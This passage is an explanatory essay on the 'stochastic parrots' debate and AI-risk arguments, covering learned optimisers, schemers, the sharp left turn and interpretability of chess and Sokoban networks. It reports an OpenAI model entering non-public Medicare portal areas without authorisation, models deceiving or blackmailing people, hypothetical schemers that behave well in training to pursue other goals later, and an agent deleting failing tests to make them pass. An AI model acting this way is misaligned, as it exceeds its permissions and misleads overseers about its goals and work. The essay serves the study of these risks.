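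Bender and colleagues described much of that harm in 2021. They cited an estimate that training one transformer, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as 57 average people emit in a year. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, to suffer the environmental effects of ever larger English models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

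"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objects to the text that developers used to train language models. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly to do with sex, which probably also removed a good deal of harmless writing by LGBTQ people. Models learn the prejudices in the remaining text and repeat them in new text, which may be used to train later models.

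Other harms come from fluent text. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. Bender and colleagues also warned that extremists could use a language model to fill a message board with invented members, so that potential recruits would think they were among many like-minded people.

Only some of these harms depend much on the premise that the model lacks understanding. A model that understood every word would take just as much energy to train and could still reveal private information it had memorised. The premise matters more for the mistranslation and the invented extremists, where readers take fluent text for the words of someone who means it. Bender and colleagues thought a system without understanding could still do serious damage, and concluded that applications designed to "believably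 mimic humans bring risk of extreme harms".

In their 2023 statement on the pause letter, the paper's authors supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them (quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the summary on the website of Gebru's research institute, DAIR, attributes the harms to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and calls for regulation to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have.

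Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna developed this argument in an essay for Scientific American. They contrasted an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity" with wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to destroy the world both exaggerate what the technology can do.

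The argument's weak step is the inference that a system without aims cannot cause a catastrophe. A computer virus has no aims, but it can still shut down a hospital. To rule out much larger accidents, one would have to show that they require aims or that language models will never be capable enough to cause them, and calling the models "only statistics" shows neither.

Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people is a separate, empirical question. The letter attracted attention, but some of that attention went to its critics. *AI Harms Are Already Here* (2023), which the research organisation Data & Society published five days after Daily Nous printed the letter, referred readers to the DAIR statement and called for binding rules to protect people from existing systems.

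The point about responsibility is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the premise. Even if a model had aims of its own, a company would still have decided to build it and connect it to the internet.

### Unreliable systems that people trust

Other critics infer that a merely statistical system will be unreliable, and therefore dangerous wherever people trust it. Marcus and Davis (2020) wrote that GPT-3's performance was "unreliable" and its understanding of causes shaky, and that a hundred times more training data had helped "only a bit". Murray, writing for the University of California, quotes a researcher who studies how language models work and who declined to sign the pause letter. The researcher thought the real danger was that the models were "misleadingly intelligent", good enough for companies to use them in critical applications but less reliable than they seemed. Marcus shared that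 worry and signed the letter.

The danger depends on how much people check as well as on how often the system is wrong. If a check always catches a mistake, then

share of answers that are wrong and go unnoticed = error rate × share of answers nobody checks

Suppose one system gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, and its users check 95 per cent of all its answers. The mistakes they miss make up 0.5 per cent of all answers. Another system gets only 2 per cent wrong, but its users trust it more and check only 60 per cent, so the more accurate system lets more mistakes through, at 0.8 per cent of all answers. This is why Bender and colleagues worried about fluent translations, which lack the clumsy wording that would make a reader suspect a mistake.

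This argument has the best evidence of the three, but the evidence is about errors, not about statistical methods. A statistical speech recogniser can be very accurate, and a hand-written program can have a serious bug. Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3, and later models do many things that it couldn't. Anyone who wants to use a current model for medical records needs to know its error rate on them, and would need the same figure for a system of explicit rules.

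### Good conduct as imitation

Engineers train models to be honest and refuse harmful requests. If the models are only imitating, they may have learned what good conduct looks like in situations similar to those in training, and may behave quite differently elsewhere.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a related argument to a United States Senate forum in December 2023 (Russell, 2023, *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*). He contrasted language models with systems such as navigation apps, whose users supply the objective. Because developers train language models to imitate people, Russell expected the models to acquire human-like objectives, including persuasion. He thought nobody could determine what those objectives were or when they might become active. For example, he imagined chatbots with hundreds of millions of users gradually making people more hostile to China,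 and so making nuclear war more likely, "for no good reason".

In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) connect reported cases of models deceiving, threatening or blackmailing people with patterns of human interaction that the models have learned, though many readers take these cases as signs of malign agency. If the behaviour is learned in this way, a model can make a threat without malice when its situation resembles those in which people make threats.

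A system that copies people who have aims may behave much as they would, whether or not it has aims itself. Critics who argue that imitation rules out danger overlook this possibility.

Russell also reported that students at MIT had obtained detailed advice from language models on creating new pathogens, despite safeguards, and that removing the safeguards from openly available models was "trivially easy". This is good evidence that training at the time was fragile, but weaker evidence that the models' good conduct was imitation, because further training can change almost anything a network does, including how well it adds numbers.

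The risk argument doesn't need the premise that models are "only statistics". If a model tells the truth whenever its trainers check, its record fits both the rule "tell the truth" and the rule "tell the truth when someone can check". The examples alone don't favour either rule, just as sums of small numbers don't distinguish plus from quus. But this is true of anything that learns from examples, including a child. It is a reason to test models in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that they will fail there. Some networks, such as the one that learned modular addition, do generalise well beyond their training examples.

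### Hinton on predicting the next word

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the usual method of training neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He accepts that language models learn by predicting the next word but denies that this makes them mere statistics. He thinks a system can't predict the next word really well without understanding what came before it.

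One of Hinton's examples is a puzzle he gave to GPT-4. The rooms in a house are blue, white or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. The owner wants all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones to fade. He thought a program that only tracked which words tend to occur together would not have produced this answer.

Whether prediction requires understanding seems to depend on what is being predicted. BERT and the network trained on the paths of planets learned easier ways to predict well, but the network that learned modular addition couldn't get new sums right until it had a general method. Hinton's reply is therefore a good objection to anyone who argues that a model can't understand because it was trained to predict, but prediction doesn't guarantee understanding.

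The reply also doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, because a system could understand how to cause harm without being inclined to, just as a doctor understands poisons. Hinton thinks AI might wipe out humanity, but to argue for this he needs further premises about what goals such systems will have and whether people could stop them.

### Judging a system by what it does

Another reply is that the harm a system can cause depends on what it does, however we describe its workings. In his statement to the Senate forum, Russell wrote that films wrongly present machine consciousness as the danger. "Competence is the problem", he wrote, just as a chess player loses to a program because it plays better.

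People concerned with present harms have used the same reply. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the organisers of the pause letter had also cited, argued that AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to make serious risks worse, and complained that other important risks got less "Hollywood-level attention" (PC Gamer, *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*).

An incident in Australia shows what this reply can settle. In June 2026, an OpenAI model researching public health care costs entered parts of a government website, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, that the government says were not public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June and that OpenAI notified the responsible agency on 10 September. In *How we will do better for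 Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation".

Some details are in dispute. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged access to aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said that the model had also written files to an internal server, but investigators had not confirmed this by late September. Neither side had found evidence that the model reached any patient's records.

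Someone could describe this model as a next-token predictor throughout, but in an agent some of the predicted tokens are commands that another program carries out, and the website responded to those commands. The model reached the same files, and 84 days passed before OpenAI told the agency, whether or not the model understood what it was doing. The case therefore counts against the view that a system without real agency can't do unauthorised things. It also supports the parrot paper on responsibility, since a company chose to run the model with internet access.

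The model's workings matter more for preventing the next incident. It may have picked up a habit from programmers who look for data by trying nearby web addresses, in which case training it out of that habit might be enough. But if it was looking for any route to the figures, closing one might only have sent it to another. A list of the files it opened wouldn't distinguish these explanations. The claim that only conduct matters is therefore right about damage already done, but much less useful for predicting new damage.

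The incident is also weak evidence of catastrophic risk. It shows that a model can cross a boundary while doing an ordinary task, but not that it would resist being stopped or could do harm on a much larger scale.

### Stuart Russell's parrots

Russell wrote of "randomized parrots" in 2020, at about the time Bender, Gebru and their co-authors coined "stochastic parrots". He has also spent years warning that AI might cause human extinction. In his 2023 statement he still accepted that an apparently original answer might come from "blending and mapping existing answers". He thought that language models were probably one piece of the puzzle of general-purpose AI, but that nobody knew its shape or what other pieces were missing.

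Two years later, he doubted that chatbots would lead to such AI and suggested that they had "reached pretty much the plateau". But *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), which reports these doubts, also reports that he had signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until it could be done safely. In February 2026 he compared the race between AI companies to Russian roulette, according to *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026).

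Later in 2026 Russell rated the technology more highly. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, quotes him as saying that reasoning models have in principle "no formal limits". Russell described an approaching point at which AI systems achieve their objectives whatever people want, and an earlier point after which too little time remains to learn how to control them. Most people he talked to thought the earlier point had already passed.

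Russell's opinion of language models went down and then up, while his warning stayed much the same. The warning rests on the separate premises that companies are trying to build machines more capable than people, by whatever method works, and that nobody knows how to control such machines. Someone who accepts those premises can regard today's models as parrots and still fear what these companies will build next.

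Russell's proposals also overlap with those of people who reject his fears. He wanted developers to prove to regulators that a system was safe before releasing it, and he wanted "red lines" that no system may cross. One was breaking into other computer systems, and he proposed taking any system that did so off the market immediately. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues on the parrot paper would probably describe the Medicare incident quite differently, but they also want rules that hold the company to account.

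### Underestimation and over-trust

Some cases fit Dan Kagan-Kans's complaint that the parrot idea led people to treat questions about AI's abilities as settled. Bender and Koller's prediction about the octopus and the bear doesn't hold for current chatbots. Russell suggested a plateau months before OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture.

In an article dated January 2026, Bender offered an alternative to the claim that language models reason, proposing that the system models the distribution of word forms and the people testing it mistake this for reasoning. That might explain a high score on a badly designed test, but not the computer-checked proofs produced later that year, because a proof checker doesn't read meaning into what it checks.

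But people with other views underestimated the models too. Russell said in 2023 that every AI researcher he had spoken to in the past year now thought general-purpose AI was much closer than they had previously believed. Presumably many of them had never regarded the models as parrots, so that view can't fully explain why people underestimated them.

Survey evidence is indirect. In the 2022 survey in which 51 per cent of language researchers thought that a text-only model could understand language, 36 per cent thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Even if everyone in the smaller group also belonged to the larger one, at least about 15 per cent of respondents thought that such a model could understand language but did not find the catastrophe plausible. The survey does not show whether either belief made anyone's predictions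 worse.

The parrot view has not made its supporters complacent about policy. Data & Society used the DAIR statement to argue for more regulation and against industry self-regulation. If the view did any harm, it was more likely by influencing which dangers advocates prepared for. For example, rules written for biased or inaccurate text may not cover an agent that enters a government website.

It is also hard to show that people over-trust machines because they believe machines understand. People confided in ELIZA, a chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, although it worked by a few hand-written rules. If someone typed "You hate me", it could reply "What makes you think I hate you?" Fluent replies seem to be enough to win some people's trust, whatever they believe about the machine.

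The opposite theory can also lead people to trust a chatbot too much. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a court document citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge that he had taken it for a kind of search engine, and so he had trusted it to look up real cases.

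## Risk arguments about whether networks search or use heuristics

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Many of them worry more about a network that runs a very general algorithm than about one that only matches patterns. They have therefore turned the contrast into a technical question of whether training produces networks that search for ways to reach an objective or networks that apply many heuristics.

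### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches through possible weights for those with a low penalty. The network it produces need not be an optimiser, but if it is, it is called a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

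A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. Whether something is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal procedure (the algorithmic level, the middle of Marr's three), and not just on whether its behaviour is useful.

Programmers choose the training objective, but a learned optimiser may pursue a different one. Suppose they reward an agent for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is green in every training maze. (The original version of this example has red doors.) A learned optimiser might search for a route to the exit or to anything green, and either would score perfectly in training. In a new maze with a grey exit and a green plant in a far corner, the agent that searches for a route to anything green would plan an efficient route to the plant, and would find another if a corridor were closed. An agent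 with only heuristics, such as "turn towards anything green", might also set off for the plant, but it would probably get stuck at the closed corridor.

A network that searches for ways to achieve the wrong objective would be dangerous because it could stay competent in unfamiliar situations while pursuing a goal nobody intended. In the worst case that Hubinger and colleagues consider, a very capable network finds that behaving well during training is the best way to achieve its own objective later. They did not think any system in 2019 was a dangerous learned optimiser.

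### Whether training favours search

One argument for expecting networks to search is that a search program is compact. A route through a maze with 1,000 left-or-right choices takes 1,000 bits to store, and ten such routes take 10,000, but a program that can search any maze stays the same length. If training tends to find simple solutions, it may find the search program.

The other argument concerns variety. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the remaining options. Let P be the total that training can supply, N the number of quite different tasks, and f(x) the cost of building a searcher that adds x bits of its own on each task. Each task then gets

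(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and building a searcher that adds 10 bits to each task uses 500 of it. With 10 tasks, each task gets 100 bits without the searcher and 60 with it, so heuristics are better. With 100 tasks, each gets 10 bits without the searcher and 15 with it, so search is better. The model is very simple, but it shows why a network that constantly faces new situations might benefit from searching.

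Other alignment researchers reply that training selects for the best performance from a network of fixed size, not for the shortest program, and that search uses computation the network could spend on better heuristics. Search also usually repeats the same step many times. A transformer can't rerun a layer within a single pass, so it would need a separate copy of the step in each layer. Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They thought limits on running time would favour heuristics, and that gradual training might never reach a search procedure that was useless until most of it was in place.

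Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Some people mean evaluating many candidates and choosing the best, while others mean any general method for solving a wide range of problems. A chess grandmaster with one second to move can't examine many lines, so they rely on heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis. Many researchers expect networks to mix search and heuristics in a similar way, with no clear point at which heuristics become search.

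### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like search. Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine, provides a test. Its network normally guides a conventional search program, but it also plays well without that program, using one pass through 15 layers for each move.

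In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, advised by Stuart Russell, studied Leela's neural network without the engine's search algorithm. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't, because simple heuristics are less likely to solve these. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight.

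To test this, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations for the changed board into its processing of the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the third move lands had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Among the squares they did not expect to matter, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 per cent. A probe identified the third move's landing square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in an untrained copy of the network.

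This is strong evidence of look-ahead, because the researchers predicted which squares should matter and then changed them. The evidence for a learned optimiser is weaker, since they followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that Leela considers alternatives and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this varied greatly with the position.

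Look-ahead doesn't always determine Leela's move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, Leela would have chosen the winning move at an earlier layer but ended up choosing another. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, but 87 per cent of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly shifted Leela's choice towards safe play. When the researchers changed the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on that choice, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

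Leela had learned by imitating the results of a search program, which would have chosen the winning move in nearly all these positions. Leela's cautious play probably came from ordinary games, where caution usually helps. So even after researchers find an algorithm in a network, they still have to learn when the algorithm's result determines the network's output.

### Plans in Sokoban and small transformers

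In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied recurrent networks that learned the game from rewards, with no planner built in. A recurrent network can repeat the same computation any number of times, which removes one objection to learned search.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a plan in the network's activations that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) changed such plans in an agent and found that its behaviour changed too.

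In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe part of the mechanism. They found activations that record which way a box will move if it reaches a given square. The network extends the resulting paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and gives obstacles negative values. Each extension follows a local rule that an observer might call a heuristic, but the network builds a plan by applying these rules repeatedly, so a network can search by means of heuristics. However, these plans lead to goals marked on the board, so they don't show that the network has an objective it would pursue in a different kind of task.

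Small transformers can also learn to optimise. Jenner and colleagues cite work by Johannes von Oswald, Ekin Akyürek and others on transformers that seem to run a learning algorithm while they process a prompt. Suppose the prompt pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 6, and the network must find the number that multiplies each input. Gradient descent starts with a guess, say 0, and repeatedly changes it to reduce the error. With a suitable step size, the next guesses are 1.5, 2.25 and 2.625, which approach 3. Each layer of a transformer could carry out one such step. This fits the definition of a learned optimiser fairly well, but the objective is only to match the examples in the prompt, which doesn't require any aim in the outside world.

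### Counting possible goals

Finding that a network searches wouldn't show what it searches for. Some researchers have tried to estimate that by counting the possible goals. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, considered what he called schemers, networks that behave well in training only so that they can pursue other goals later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, whereas a network that behaves well for its own sake needs a fairly specific one. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

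Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to answer every problem while getting the examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

Almost all of the ways a network could fit its training data give wrong answers to most new problems. By Carlsmith's reasoning, the network should have failed on them, but it generalised. Belrose and Pope concluded that training doesn't choose evenly among the possibilities, so counting them can't tell us what training will produce.

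They also denied that a network is likely to have a separate slot for its goal. They thought it learns many heuristics, and that a "goal" is usually our summary of the resulting behaviour. Even an explicit inner objective might not lead to cunning plans. They imagined a hospital system that generates many treatment plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it would find absurd ones that the classifier wrongly rated as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. They put the chance that future systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

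Evan Hubinger and others replied that the parody relies on the wrong count. Training chooses weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same simple behaviour. Suppose ten bits specify a network. A rule that needs three of them leaves seven free, so 128 settings produce it, while a rule that needs all ten has one. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules, and correctly predicts that networks often generalise.

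This corrected count's implications for goals are less clear. One commenter argued that leaving the goal to chance takes less specification than making it "helpfulness", so most settings would have some other goal. But training would remove many of those goals if the network acted on them openly, so the argument works only if the network already understands its situation well enough to hide them. The commenter agreed that counting provides negligible evidence of doom if scheming is ruled out for other reasons.

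A video-game experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how an agent can go wrong without scheming. The agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still went right, much as the maze agent would go to the plant. But putting the coin in random places in about 2 per cent of training games was enough to correct this. Countless strange rules also fitted those games, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

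A later post, *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), gives the general form of the argument with the condition "absent any strong reason" to expect the rarer outcome. What we know about how networks generalise seems to be such a reason in many ordinary cases, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 0.1 per cent for much more capable systems. The objections to counting also don't affect the possibility that training rewards deception directly, for example when people give high ratings to a false but pleasing answer.

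### Soares on competence and good conduct

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares predicted that at some point an AI system would become able to master fields far outside its training, but that its good conduct would not carry over. He called this the "sharp left turn".

Soares argued that a system learns the same general lessons about accurate thinking from many different tasks, and that these lessons have a simple structure, like the laws of arithmetic. He argued that no similar structure leads a system to the goals its developers want. In the maze example, an agent with a wrong map walks into walls whether it is heading for the exit or the plant, so every maze helps to correct its map, but only a maze that separates the exit from green things can correct its objective.

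His main analogy is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. People came to enjoy food and sex, which usually helped them do that. When they became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms instead of making reproduction their goal.

The argument treats competence as something like one general algorithm and good conduct as a set of local habits. The evidence from inside networks doesn't fit that division well. Competence can also be local, as Llama's arithmetic heuristics show, and in Leela a local habit of caution overrides the result of a more general procedure. But Sandmann and colleagues also found that when the usual search program runs on top of the network, the engine recovers the winning moves if it has enough time. More computation then let the general method override the habit, as Soares would expect. Caution in chess is very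 different from honesty, though, and in this case it was the mistake.

Critics have also questioned the analogy with evolution, because developers can see a problem coming and change the training, which evolution couldn't do. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities, and partly attributes the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems. A commenter on the review argued that abilities will probably grow fairly smoothly, so developers can correct each generation before they train the next. The reviewer answered that the absence of a sharp turn so far doesn't show that there will never be one.

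*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes a broader complaint, that a later argument by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky offers no theory that data could refute. Soares had acknowledged a related difficulty in 2022, when he wrote that people who doubted his model would probably keep doubting it until it was too late, because most of the early evidence he expected had already appeared. He did say that a better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Because he expected little more early evidence, his claim is hard to test at present, but the video-game result still counts against a strong version of it, which says that training can't easily correct a wrong objective.

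Soares has a separate worry that applies even if networks contain no neat algorithm. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, he predicted that if we understood how language models work, we would find "all sorts of coincidences and hacks". Such a mess would be hard to direct, and untangling it would also make the system more capable, probably before it made the system safer. In a small example of this gain in capability, Sandmann and colleagues were able to raise Leela's score on a general set of puzzles from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent once they understood its cautious habit.

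Soares can hold both views, since a messy system might later become more orderly. But if an orderly search process and a messy collection of heuristics are both alarming, then learning which one a network contains can't by itself support or weaken his pessimism. It can only change which kind of failure people should prepare for.

### Systematic and incoherent failure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure those kinds of failure. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

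error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from each other. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should have high bias. The researchers define incoherence as the variance divided by the total error.

For example, a bathroom scale that reads 2 kg too high on average, with a variance of 1, has an error of 4 + 1 = 5 and an incoherence of 1/5, or 20 per cent. A better scale that reads 0.5 kg too high on average, with a variance of 0.75, has an error of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and an incoherence of 75 per cent. The better scale is more incoherent although both parts of its error are smaller, so high incoherence doesn't mean a system is getting worse.

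Hägele and colleagues tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming and questions about safety. Failures became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder problems take longer, but longer attempts at the same question also had more incoherent failures than shorter ones, even though both were about equally accurate. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less coherent, though that trend was noisy.

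In another experiment, they trained transformers to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the transformers' size increased, their bias fell faster than their variance. The transformers seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably. This counts against the fear that a network will become a capable optimiser before it has the right objective, at least when all the training examples show the right objective.

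The tasks in the study had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues didn't think the training had rewarded the wrong thing. They worried that when training did reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improved. They concluded that future failures would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and that researchers should pay more attention to faults in the training objective.

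A system with a consistent goal can also produce varied results. A burglar who tries a different window each night, for example, has the same goal every night. In most of its tests, the study measured answers and the results of programs, which make it hard to tell whether the goal varied or only the means of pursuing it.

People can reduce variance by averaging several attempts. Averaging ten readings from the better scale cuts the variance from 0.75 to 0.075 but leaves the bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

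### Reasoning traces and agents

A transformer's fixed number of layers was one of the main reasons to doubt that it could search very far, but writing out steps eases that limit. A reasoning model can write down an option, examine its consequences, reject it and try another. Sandmann and colleagues compare this to Leela, because the language model guides a search through possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning then trains the model on the successful ones. A slow written search may later become a quick heuristic.

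Written reasoning steps could make search inside the network either more or less likely. Hubinger and colleagues expected memory to favour learned optimisers, because it lets them store intermediate results, and a reasoning trace is a form of memory. But they also thought that building a search into the system would make the network less likely to learn its own. A program that makes a model list several plans and choose the best has such a search built in.

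Part of an agent's objective may also be written out in the user's instruction, though the weights still affect how the model interprets it. A programming agent told to make all the tests pass might repair the program or delete the tests that fail. Researchers who looked only for a search procedure inside the network could overlook this kind of optimisation, because it takes place in the written text and in the agent's repeated actions.

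The closed corridor suggests a test of the whole system. Testers could block an agent's usual route to a result and see whether it finds another, including one it isn't supposed to use. They would need to repeat the test many times, since results on long tasks tend to vary. If an agent takes a forbidden route in 1 run out of 50, there is about an 82 per cent chance that it won't do so in any of ten runs.
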